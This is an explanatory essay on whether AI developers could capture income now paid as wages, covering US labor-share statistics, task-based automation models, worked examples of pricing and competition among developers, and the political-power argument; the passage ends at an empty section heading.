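# AI Developers' Revenue, the Labor Share and the Concentration of Political Power

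## The labor share, and the argument that AI could redirect it

The labor share is the part of a country's or firm's income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of companies, land and loans. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, an Axios article, lists it as corporate profits, dividends, rents and interest, which economists usually group together as "capital". Some technology executives and economists argue that artificial intelligence could change this division. If AI systems do work that people are now paid to do, money that employers used to spend on wages could go instead to AI developers, the few companies that train and sell the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The worry is political as well as economic. Wages give workers bargaining power and governments a tax base, and voters might find it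 hard to control companies that had taken a large part of both.

### One firm's accounts

A hypothetical bookkeeping firm has ten bookkeepers and revenue of $1,000,000 a year. It spends $200,000 on things it buys from other firms, such as software, electricity and its office lease. The remaining $800,000 is its value added. Statisticians calculate national output by adding up value added rather than revenue, because revenue would count the electricity twice, once at the power company and again in the bookkeeping firm's fees. Each bookkeeper costs $60,000 a year in wages and benefits, so the firm's wage bill is $600,000 and its labor share of value added is 75 percent. If the firm has no debts, pays no taxes and owns computers that never wear out, the other $200,000 of value added is profit.

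In economics, rent is income above the minimum someone would accept to supply a good, a skill or an investment. Suppose the owner of a bookkeeping firm makes a profit of $200,000 and could earn $150,000 by putting the same money into another business of similar risk. Then $50,000 of the profit is rent, and the owner would stay in bookkeeping without it. Workers can earn rents too. A bookkeeper who is paid $60,000 but would take the job for $55,000 earns a rent of $5,000.

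Now a developer offers the firm an AI system that can do the work of four bookkeepers. If the firm lays off four people, its wage bill drops by $240,000. Where that money goes depends on prices, which the technology does not determine. The table gives four possible outcomes, in thousands of dollars a year.

| Case | Revenue | Paid to the AI developer | Value added | Wage bill | Profit | Labor share |
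|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 600 | 200 | 75% |
| Cheap AI, four bookkeepers go, fees stay the same | 1,000 | 40 | 760 | 360 | 400 | 47% |
| Cheap AI, four bookkeepers go, rival firms force fees down | 800 | 40 | 560 | 360 | 200 | 64% |
| Expensive AI, four bookkeepers go, fees stay the same | 1,000 | 220 | 580 | 360 | 220 | 62% |
| Cheap AI, all ten stay and serve more clients | 1,240 | 40 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 60% |

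When AI is cheap and the firm's fees stay the same, the owner keeps most of the money that used to go to wages. When rival firms buy the same system and cut their fees, that money goes to clients instead, and the owner's profit returns to its old level. The developer collects most of the $240,000 only when it can charge a high price, and this is the case that the worry about AI developers concerns. When all ten bookkeepers stay, the developer earns its $40,000 and nobody loses pay, but the labor share still falls because profit grew and wages did not.

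A developer's revenue is therefore a poor measure of income taken from workers, since it can be higher or lower than the wages they lose. Revenue also differs from the developer's own income. Out of its $220,000, the developer might pay $150,000 to other firms for compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run AI models) and $40,000 to its own staff, leaving $30,000 of profit. The country's wage bill also shrinks by less than the firm's if the four bookkeepers find other jobs. If those jobs pay $45,000 each, the national loss is $60,000 a year, before counting what the developer and its suppliers pay their employees.

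A country's labor share would fall by the same amount whether the firm's owner or the AI developer kept the savings, so it doesn't show which of them did. In each of the two cases where four people go and fees stay the same, the developer's receipts and the firm's value added total $800,000, and the six remaining bookkeepers get 45 percent of that.

### The American labor share and wage bill

The United States has two official measures of the labor share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put it at 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau had reported 52.8 percent for the quarter before. This measure leaves out government, nonprofit institutions, households and farms, and covers about 76 percent of the economy. To separate wages from profit in the earnings of self-employed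 people, the bureau assumes that they earn the same hourly wage as employees in the same sector.

The other measure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay and benefits, as a share of gross domestic income, the sum of all incomes that people and companies earn from producing the country's output. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, employees received 53.0 percent in 2021, 51.4 percent in 2024 and 50.9 percent in 2025. Their share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 with less than half of income going to workers, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The Bureau's figure for 1929, the first year on record, is 49.5 percent. Corporate profits reached a record share in the third quarter of 2026, according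 to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

The two measures differ by a few points because they are defined differently, so their movements matter more than their levels. Both have fallen to or near the bottom of their range. GDN Online says the decline goes back decades and links it to weaker unions and globalization.

Total pay can rise even as labor's share of income falls. American employers paid $15.77 trillion in wages and benefits in 2025, up from $15.05 trillion the year before, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Income*. Wages and salaries alone ran at an annual rate of $13.55 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 percent more than a year earlier, according to the bureau's *Compensation of Employees*. One percentage point of the labor share is now worth roughly $310 billion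 a year, so the half-point drop between 2024 and 2025 cost employees about $150 billion, assuming total income would have been the same without the drop.

The labor share falls whenever pay per unit of output rises more slowly than the price of that output. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, American businesses paid 1.4 percent more in compensation for each unit they produced, while the price of the unit rose 4.7 percent. The rest of the price, which is mostly profit, interest, taxes and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, rose 8.8 percent per unit. In the third quarter, the annual rate of corporate profits rose by $206 billion, while that of wages and salaries rose by $99 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

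World figures for the labor share are much less reliable. In many poor countries a large part of the workforce is self-employed, so the result depends heavily on how much of a farmer's or street trader's income statisticians assume is pay for work.

It is unclear how much of the recent decline in the American labor share comes from AI. Axios mentions researchers who think that AI is already squeezing pay. But the same article cites Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who found that returns on capital moved to a higher level around the pandemic, when few firms were using generative AI. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a similar doubt from Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who says that the productivity gains to date predate AI. The record low is therefore not, on its own, evidence of AI's effect on the labor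 share.

### The argument in five steps

The fear that AI developers will end up with both the money and the power combines a series of claims, any one of which can be false while the others are true.

1. AI replaces paid work. Employers hand to AI systems a large part of the tasks they now pay people to do, and new paid tasks do not appear fast enough to make up for it. This fails if firms mostly use AI to produce more with the same staff, or if people who lose one job soon find another at similar pay.
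2. Developers keep a large part of what employers save. It fails if the savings stay with the employers or reach customers as lower prices, as they did for the bookkeeping firm's clients.
3. Few developers share the money. If dozens of companies sold comparable models, or if anyone could download a good one and run it, there might be plenty of income but no small group holding it.
4. The money becomes political influence, through campaign donations, lobbying, ownership of media, or a government's dependence on the companies' products. Here the chain can break because the spending buys little, because the law limits it, or because the rich owners want different things.
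5. Workers and taxpayers lose the leverage that used to check such companies. A strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers, and a government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep wage earners employed and reasonably content. But citizens would still have votes and courts, and a government might learn to tax profits as well as it taxes wages.

The step about keeping the savings and the step about few developers can each be true without the other. They are easy to confuse because having few competitors is the most obvious reason a seller can charge a lot. But three companies in a price war may earn almost nothing, and thirty companies may all do well if each dominates a specialty.

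The whole argument is less likely to hold than any single step in it. Someone who gave each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would give the whole about 17 percent. That figure can mislead, however, because the later steps can happen without the earlier ones. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, cites a Financial Times estimate that AI investment added $550 billion to the net worth of American technology billionaires in 2025. Much of that wealth comes from share prices, which reflect the profits investors expect, and it can pay for lobbying whether or not employers save on wages. Workers could also lose bargaining power while developers earn very little, if employers kept all the savings.

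### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

The most prominent version of the argument comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns of "personal fortunes well into the trillions" for a powerful few, and of the outsize political influence that would come with them. Angelo reports that in a podcast interview the following month, Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident", which would make luck part of the reason some people lead these companies.

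Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* that Amodei expects AI to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. To protect jobs, he wants developers to steer business customers away from "cost savings" (the same output with fewer people) and toward "innovation" (more output with the same people). He concedes that the market will produce both and hopes only to buy time. To counter concentrated wealth, he calls for progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies' profits. He warns billionaires that if they do not support a good version of these taxes, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In a passage reproduced on the blog *soup of numbers and operations*, Amodei goes further and asks the winners of the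 AI boom to give up "both their wealth and their power", citing Rockefeller and Carnegie as industrialists who felt they owed society something.

Amodei has an interest in the matter. Kahn calls the essay partly a marketing message, because Anthropic sells itself to businesses on safety, though he does not accuse Amodei of insincerity. But Amodei says that warning about risks is not in the company's commercial interest. The forecasts also deserve some caution. Early in 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. By January 2026 that was largely true at Anthropic, but the figure at most other businesses was 20 to 40 percent. The step in the argument where AI replaces paid work depends on the rest of the economy adopting AI, which can lag well behind what the models can do.

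In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, the economist and Nobel laureate Paul Krugman (2026) argues that the AI shock will do more harm because wealth and political influence in the United States are already extremely unequal. Krugman contrasts this with the America of the 1950s and 1960s, when incomes and fortunes were much closer together. On this view, the state of politics when the technology arrives matters most. Krugman has since connected rising profits, stagnant wages and the "reality of rising oligarchy" with the likely effects of AI. Joseph Stiglitz, also a Nobel laureate, makes a more general political argument in *The Road to Freedom*. According to Fortune's summary of the book, Stiglitz argues that when money dominates politics, policy favors people who are already powerful, and that freedom depends on institutions strong enough to check private power.

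Most skeptics dispute one step in the argument. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, doubts forecasts that the labor share will fall steeply. Economists who expect strong competition among developers accept that AI may replace much work, but think the price of using it will fall toward the cost of running it, so the gains will go to the firms that buy AI and to their customers. Krugman leaves open whether this will happen and points out that new technologies can destroy monopolies as well as create them.

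Economists who see a bubble object to the argument for a different reason. In the *September/October 2026* issue of Dollars & Sense, Yeva Nersisyan and L. Randall Wray describe an economy that runs on speculative finance, stagnant wages and AI hype, and compare it to the one that collapsed in 1929. They agree that wealth has become dangerously concentrated. But if they are right about a crash, much of the AI wealth could disappear before developers receive the money now paid in wages that their investors are counting on.

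## How economic models of automation divide income between people and machines

The bookkeeping example assumed that AI could replace four people out of ten and that nothing else in the economy changed. To estimate automation's effect on a whole country's wages, economists often use a task-based model. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the version that a lot of later work builds on. It mainly helps with the first step of the argument, whether AI replaces paid work faster than new paid work appears. Economists can also use it to calculate how much income could shift away from wages. These models don't usually show which company collects that income, because economists who use them mostly assume that competition keeps prices close to costs.

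### Tasks and the boundary between people and machines

In a task-based model, making anything means completing a number of separate tasks. Producing a client's yearly accounts, for example, involves collecting the receipts, entering them, matching them with the bank statement, looking for mistakes and explaining the result to the client. Machines can do only some of these tasks, and for those the firm uses a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Economists order the tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and write I for the fraction that machines do. Automation moves the boundary between machine and human tasks, which increases I.

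When machines take over a task, the people who did it have to compete for the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. This is the displacement effect. Automation also cuts the firm's costs. If the firm lowers its price, clients buy more accounts or spend the savings on something else, and either way firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. The size of this productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is. Software that matches receipts for 2 percent less than a bookkeeper costs can displace as many bookkeepers as software that does it almost for free, but it saves the firm very little. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technology "so-so", and it is the worst kind for workers.

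Workers also gain when someone invents a task that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect and show that it always raises the labor share and the demand for labor. The effect has been large in the past. According to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), David Autor and colleagues traced new American job titles over eight decades and found that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

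Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment grew more slowly in the thirty years before their study than in earlier decades because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks and productivity grew more slowly. Their work on industrial robots, which *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* also summarizes, compared local labor markets in the United States. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent, so displacement outweighed the gains from productivity in those places.

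Whether new tasks will protect workers from AI depends partly on what makes a task new. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) splits jobs into much smaller steps than the usual occupational lists do. Writing prompts for AI systems is a new job, for example, but its steps are old: deciding what you want, typing a request, reading the answer, judging it and trying again. On this view, new jobs recombine old steps, and they will keep appearing around any steps that AI can't do. But if AI can do every step, it can do a new job as soon as the job is invented, and the record of new jobs since 1940 is a poor guide to what will happen.

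### A formula for the labor share

Suppose AI does a fraction I of all tasks and people do the rest. A unit of a human task costs p and a unit of an AI task costs q. The elasticity of substitution, e, measures how easily buyers replace one task with another when relative prices change. With e = 0.5, a task whose price falls by 10 percent relative to the others sells about 5 percent more.

In the standard version of the model, the amount that buyers purchase of each task is proportional to its price raised to the power −e. Spending is price times amount, so spending on each task is proportional to its price raised to the power 1 − e. Human tasks therefore bring in (1 − I)p^(1−e) and AI tasks bring in I q^(1−e), in the same units. Labor's share, s, is the human part divided by the total:

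s = (1 − I)p^(1−e) / [(1 − I)p^(1−e) + I q^(1−e)]

The table shows the labor share for three values of e when AI does nine tenths of all tasks (I = 0.9) at one hundredth of what people cost, and then the share if AI becomes another hundred times cheaper. The last column gives the amount of AI work that buyers purchase for each unit of human work at the first price.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor share, AI at 1/100 of human cost | Labor share, AI at 1/10,000 of human cost | Units of AI work per unit of human work, AI at 1/100 |
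|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 92% | 90 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 900 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 90,000 |

The elasticity matters so much because it determines whether spending on a task rises or falls when the task gets cheaper. Suppose AI does all the bookkeeping except the yearly conversation with the client. If clients want exactly one conversation with each set of accounts, they won't buy ten times as many accounts just because the AI's part costs almost nothing, so most of the bill goes to the person who holds the conversation. That is roughly the case of e = 0.5, and it explains why labor's share rises from 53 to 92 percent when AI gets even cheaper. With e = 2, clients give up the conversation for a much longer written analysis from the AI, so the human part of the bill almost disappears. At e = 1, the lower price and the larger quantity cancel out, and each side's share equals its fraction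 of the tasks.

The worry about AI developers' income therefore depends on the value of e, which few people who raise the worry mention. If e is below 1 and people keep some tasks, the companies on the AI side of the formula receive a smaller share of national income as their product gets cheaper.

Nobody knows e for AI tasks. The nearest evidence is on the elasticity between labor and capital as a whole. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports that numerous studies put this elasticity between 0.5 and 1.5, and its own estimates are 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries together. If AI costs one hundredth as much as a human, the formula leaves labor about 14 percent with an elasticity of 0.92 and about 29 percent with 0.72. The elasticity estimates come from decades in which machines did a much narrower range of things, and substitution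 between machines and people across a whole economy need not match substitution between tasks.

The example also keeps I at 0.9, although AI that gets ten thousand times cheaper would probably get better too. At e = 0.5 and one hundredth of the human cost, moving I from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts labor's share from 53 percent to 9 percent, so that share depends far more on the last few human tasks than on the price of AI. The example rules out new tasks and ignores land, buildings and every other cost. It also assumes that the price of AI work equals its cost, whereas a developer with few competitors might charge more. Income that does not go to labor goes to everyone on the AI side, including chip makers and power companies.

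The price ratio is also fixed, which is the least realistic assumption. In the row for e = 2, buyers purchase 90,000 units of AI work for every unit of human work. If there are not enough data centers to supply that much, AI will cost more than one hundredth as much as a person, or people will earn less. A full model has to solve for wages and the price of AI together, given the economy's supply of labor and computing equipment.

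### When AI can do every task

Korinek and Suh model automation up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform every task that people can. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines become able to do tasks higher in the ranking. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the main simulations.

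With a fixed stock of machines, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. At first, machines are plentiful relative to the few tasks they can do, so automating more tasks raises output, and people concentrate on the rest. As automation continues, the same machines are spread over more tasks while the workforce crowds into fewer. Eventually there are as many workers per human task as machines per machine task. Labor is then no longer scarce, some workers move back into tasks that machines also do, and a unit of labor earns the same as a unit of capital.

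The model's simplest example has one unit of capital for each unit of labor. Its formulas imply that wages rise by about 46 percent until machines do 29 percent of tasks, then fall back to their starting level by the time machines can do half. With ten times as much capital and an elasticity of only 0.2, wages climb to almost seven times their starting level, then drop by about 85 percent as the automated share of tasks rises from roughly 83 to 91 percent. In that economy, automation could raise pay for a long time until shortly before the collapse.

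The stock of machines can grow, though. Automation makes new machines profitable, so people save and build more of them, and the larger stock makes human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. With the numbers in their simulations, wages grow forever if the fraction of tasks reserved for people shrinks by less than 18 percent a year, and they grow fastest when it shrinks by 9 percent a year. Between 9 and 18 percent, labor's share of income rises toward 100 percent, by the same mechanism that produced 92 percent in the table. Above 18 percent, wages stop growing and the labor share goes to zero. The exact figures mean little because they depend on the assumption that capital in a fully automated economy produces half its own value every year, but the broader result is that a country can automate too fast for its investment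 to keep up.

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases, all starting with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and labor receiving 66 percent of income:

- In "business as usual", tasks have no upper limit of difficulty and the human fraction shrinks by 1 percent a year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages grow nearly as fast.
- In the baseline AGI case, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first and collapse before the process is complete, while output ends up growing by 18 percent a year.
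- In the aggressive AGI case, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
- In the "bout of automation", AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then recover from about the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machines to make people scarce again.

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the wage collapses to a little over a third of its starting level. A single representative household supplies all the labor and owns all the capital, so it gets back as an owner what it loses as a worker, but most real households own little capital. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of people who can still do the hardest tasks earns more and more, while pay for the rest falls to the return on a machine.

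In one of Korinek and Suh's extensions, production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, and wages eventually fall even in the business-as-usual scenario. If a tenth of income goes to that resource, wages peak after about ten years. In another extension, AI can also do research, and technology may advance so fast that wages rise without limit even after the collapse. The extension on compute is relevant to AI developers. A sudden advance in AI makes compute scarce, and its owners earn very high returns while compute replaces workers. Korinek and Suh conclude that the excess returns disappear once investors have built more data centers. That weakens the idea that owning compute is a permanent source of extraordinary income, although the adjustment might take a long time.

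#### Wages tied to compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models how such an economy develops in the long run. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, as the paper discloses. In the model, AI can do any work given enough compute, and compute grows without limit. The model distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but growth doesn't depend on. Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, feeding and housing people, logistics and science. The examples of supplementary work are hospitality, crafts, literature, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

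Restrepo proves that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. People might still do some of it, but the economy cannot rely on them alone, because their number is fixed while everything else expands. An hour of human work is then worth the compute it saves. If replacing a bookkeeper for a year would use compute that could otherwise produce $20,000 worth of goods, the bookkeeper earns $20,000. A plumber whose work takes three times as much compute to copy earns $60,000, regardless of how long either of them trained. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than the value of the compute that would replace them, because if they earned more, automating the work would be profitable.

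Wages thus stay above zero but stop growing with the economy, so the labor share falls toward zero as compute and output keep growing. Restrepo puts a human brain at roughly 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and the world's computing capacity at around 10^21 in early 2023, which might reach 10^54 in the very long run. The 2023 capacity equaled that of between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, compared with several billion people. If copying a person takes as much computation as a brain performs, compute has to grow at least ten-thousand-fold before labor loses most of its share through this mechanism. It could happen much sooner if AI systems need less computation than brains, as they already do for arithmetic.

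More surprisingly, the paper shows that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. In the proof, a small group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces what it used to produce. If markets are competitive and the economy wastes nothing, that move cannot raise total output. So the group produces no more in the zone than it was earning outside it.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, doubt that this should comfort workers today. The economy before AGI in Restrepo's comparison has no computers, whereas today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from partial to full automation could make workers worse off. *Discussion* cites research by Autor and Thompson showing that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. Korinek and Suh's model provides a numerical example of such a loss.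 After wages collapse in the model, they exactly equal the wage in an economy with no machines, but this is almost two thirds less than workers earn at the start of the simulation.

According to Restrepo, how painful the transition is depends on whether compute or knowledge of how to automate is scarce. If compute is scarce, firms automate a task only when they can spare the compute for it, so workers have time to move and total wages rise smoothly. If compute is plentiful and knowledge is scarce, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Some workers then earn a large premium because theirs is the last skill not yet automated, until a new system arrives and their pay drops suddenly. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two that differs from task to task, and they think the transition could be slow. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, in which human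 labor remains cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year.

#### Will people still want people?

The result that labor's share goes to zero depends on the premise that some finite amount of compute can replace any human work. One objection is that people sometimes want a person to do the work. Restrepo answers with the example of a therapist. An AI system might lack the human touch, but it could be available at any hour, know the patient perfectly and draw on the skill of the world's best practitioners. Restrepo argues that few patients would then insist on a human therapist, and that nobody would keep a sick child from a better doctor for the sake of warmth. On this view, the human touch only means that copying some work takes more compute.

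This seems right about medicine but less so about sport. Thompson and colleagues point out that a race between machines does not replace a race between athletes, because the audience pays to see human struggle. They accept that growth can continue without automating such work. But they note that people shift their spending toward health care, education and entertainment as they get richer, which Restrepo's equations do not allow for. If a growing part of that spending went to services that only a person can provide, labor's share would not fall to zero. In the earlier formula, the variable I would stay below 1, and buyers would not accept substitutes for the human tasks.

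Societies could also choose to reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic jobs" if people keep them human after machines can do them, and show that enough of them would keep wages growing. This protection could weaken because AI judges might become so much fairer that human ones are hard to defend, and robots might become hard to tell from people. A government could also slow automation. In their simulation, a planner who wants the fastest wage growth leaves automation alone for the first 14 years and then holds it back, so wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of the output that full automation would have brought.

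### A falling share with rising pay

Total American pay rose between 2024 and 2025 even though labor's share fell. The average hourly wage can also rise while the labor share falls, because it equals output per hour multiplied by that share. If automation raises output per hour from $100 to $120 and cuts the share from 60 to 55 percent, the wage rises from $60 to $66. With the same fall in the share, the wage drops only if output per hour rises by less than about 9 percent.

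In the worked example where AI costs one hundredth as much as human labor, an hour's pay buys far more output than in an economy where people do everything. It buys about 28 times as much when e = 0.5 and about 90 times as much when e = 2, even though labor's share in the second case is only 0.1 percent. Pay can rise this much because buyers in the example have all the AI work they want at one hundredth of the human cost.

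Autor and Kausik generalized this result. In a competitive economy where doubling both labor and capital doubles output, one labor share maximizes the average wage, and it depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Automation that lowers the labor share raises wages if the share is above that level and cuts them if it is already below. As in Korinek and Suh's rise and fall of wages, workers gain from handing tasks over to machines when machines are plentiful.

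They then estimated that the labor share was above the level that maximizes wages in all twelve rich countries they studied, using American data from 1954 to 2019 and data from the mid-1990s to about 2021 for the others. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share (from 60 to 59.4 percent, for example) goes with a rise of about 2.4 percent in the average wage. They calculate that the falling labor share accounts for about 16 percent of American real wage growth over those 65 years, and that a slight rise in the share in the other countries held wage growth back by about 6 percent.

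The theorem is sound, but the estimates deserve caution because they depend heavily on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, and so on the unit used to measure capital. Autor and Kausik use dollars or euros per hour. In thousands of dollars, American capital per hour would be below 1, its logarithm would be negative, and the main term of the estimate would change sign. Applying the theory requires knowing how many machines can do the work of one person, which national accounts don't record.

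The paper also notes that its result covers only falls in the labor share that come from better technology or more capital. If the share falls because companies use market power to take a larger cut, wages fall too, with no offsetting gain. That would be the case if an AI developer charged far more than its costs, or if an employer used the threat of automation to hold pay down. The paper warns that even a fall caused by better technology or more capital widens inequality, because a minority of people own most of the capital. It mentions that mineral-dependent countries often have low labor shares and few democratic freedoms, with Norway as an exception.

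Workers' pay and their share of national income can move in opposite directions, which matters for the argument about political power. If a country's wages doubled while its labor share fell to 20 percent, its workers would be richer, but its government would depend mostly on the owners of capital for revenue unless it taxed them lightly.

### How much income, and how soon

The first influential forecast from a task-based model came in 2024, when Acemoglu calculated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI would add at most 0.66 percent to total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu put the fraction at 4.6 percent and the saving at about 14 percent, an average from existing studies of generative AI tools.

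Other economists have used Acemoglu's method with different numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula in the same year and reached a very different conclusion, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Three OECD economists, Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, also started from Acemoglu's approach. They expect AI to add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, according to an abstract reproduced by the blogger himaginary in *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). Over the decade, that is five to fourteen times Acemoglu's total. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will raise productivity and output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

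Economists now publish much wider ranges. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models AI's effect on the American economy up to 2030 in three scenarios. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the substantial one, output in 2030 is 8 percent higher and employment in cognitive jobs is 4 percent lower, which is close to what the median American in the paper's survey expects. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent.

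At the current size of the American economy, those 15 points would be worth about $4.6 trillion a year. Total pay would still rise if output grew by more than a third over the same period, but the unemployed fifth would not benefit. At 15 percent annual growth, output would grow that much in a little over two years.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think the extreme scenario is very unlikely on that schedule. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and say that an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. But they expect growth of 4 to 5 percent a year over the next 10 to 15 years, rather than more than 10 percent, because economic forces slow how quickly AI's capabilities raise output. That would still be far above the 2 percent in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario.

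The effect so far is harder to determine. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, Imas first reported that gains in individual studies were not yet visible in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision of the data, Imas wrote that signs of these gains had appeared. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper whose analysis dates mostly from June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent pickup to causes that were probably at work before generative AI spread. They judge AI's effects on jobs and productivity small so far, and find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

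## Who is paid when AI does the work: pricing and competition

The task-based models in the previous section mostly assume that AI sells for about what it costs to run. Without that assumption, the money an employer used to pay a worker can go to five groups: the AI developer, the companies that supply its chips and data centers, the employer, the employer's customers and the workers who keep their jobs. The split depends mostly on what each group could do without the others. An employer won't pay a developer more than it would cost to get the work done the next cheapest way, and customers won't pay the employer more than another firm charges. The remaining workers can claim part of the saving if the employer would struggle to replace them.

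### A task that costs $100

Suppose employers pay people $100 each time they do a certain task, and people do it ten billion times a year, so the yearly wage bill is $1 trillion. The leading developer's AI system does the task with $5 of compute, and its nearest rival's does it equally well with $8. If the leader charges $20, the rival can offer $15 and take all the customers. The leader then drops to $14, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches about $8, below which the rival would lose money on every task. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

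The leader wins all the business at a little under $8 a task. It takes in about $80 billion a year, pays $50 billion for compute and keeps $30 billion. Employers save $920 billion. The leader's margin is 3 percent of the entire wage bill that its system has replaced.

The worker's wage does not affect this result. If people charged $300 for the task, the AI would still sell for $8. Estimates of developers' future revenue as a fraction of the wages AI replaces leave out the cost of the second-best AI, which matters more.

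The $920 billion goes to employers first, though competition among them may pass most of it on to customers, as with the bookkeeping firm. The developer's $30 billion has to cover training, research and salaries. Part of the $50 billion for compute may be profit for the suppliers. If the chips, buildings and electricity cost $2 a task, the suppliers earn $30 billion above their costs, the same as the developer's $30 billion.

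### No rival, or more demand

The table repeats the example without the rival, and with buyers who want more of the task when it gets cheaper. A 1 percent fall in price raises the number of tasks by about 0.5 percent in the "some growth" case and by about 1.5 percent in the "strong growth" case. Money is in billions of dollars a year. The buyers' gain is what the tasks are worth to them minus what they pay, so it counts each extra task as worth less than $100.

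| Case | Price of a task | Tasks (billions) | Developer's revenue | Paid for compute | Developer's margin | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival at $8, fixed demand | $8 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 920 |
| No rival, fixed demand | $100 | 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 0 |
| Rival at $8, some growth | $8 | 35 | 283 | 177 | 106 | 1,434 |
| Rival at $8, strong growth | $8 | 442 | 3,536 | 2,210 | 1,326 | 5,071 |
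| No rival, strong growth | $15 | 172 | 2,582 | 861 | 1,721 | 3,164 |

When no other AI can do the task, the employer's only alternative is a person, so the developer can charge almost $100 and keep nearly the whole wage bill. People who worry about AI developers have this outcome in mind. But a developer without rivals won't always charge that much. When demand grows strongly, it earns the most at $15, because the lower price sells 17 times as many tasks. Buyers then gain over $3 trillion, even though they are buying from a monopoly.

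Competition limits the price of a task but not the number of tasks. If demand grows strongly, a developer that sells at $8 takes in three and a half times the wage bill it replaced. Demand is unlikely to keep growing at that rate while the price falls by 92 percent, though. Doing 442 billion tasks would also take $2.2 trillion worth of compute a year, about 7 percent of American national income, and the price of compute would probably rise long before demand reached that level.

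A shortage of compute would change the split even if the number of tasks stayed at ten billion. Suppose other users bid for the same chips and the price of compute rises 12.5-fold. The rival's cost is now $100 a task, so the leader can charge $100. It pays $62.50 for compute and keeps $37.50. Chip and cloud companies receive $625 billion, the leader has a margin of $375 billion, and employers save nothing, even though two AI systems still compete for their business. Korinek and Suh's model suggests that such returns would shrink as investors built more data centers, but that could take years.

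### Why the number of developers could shrink

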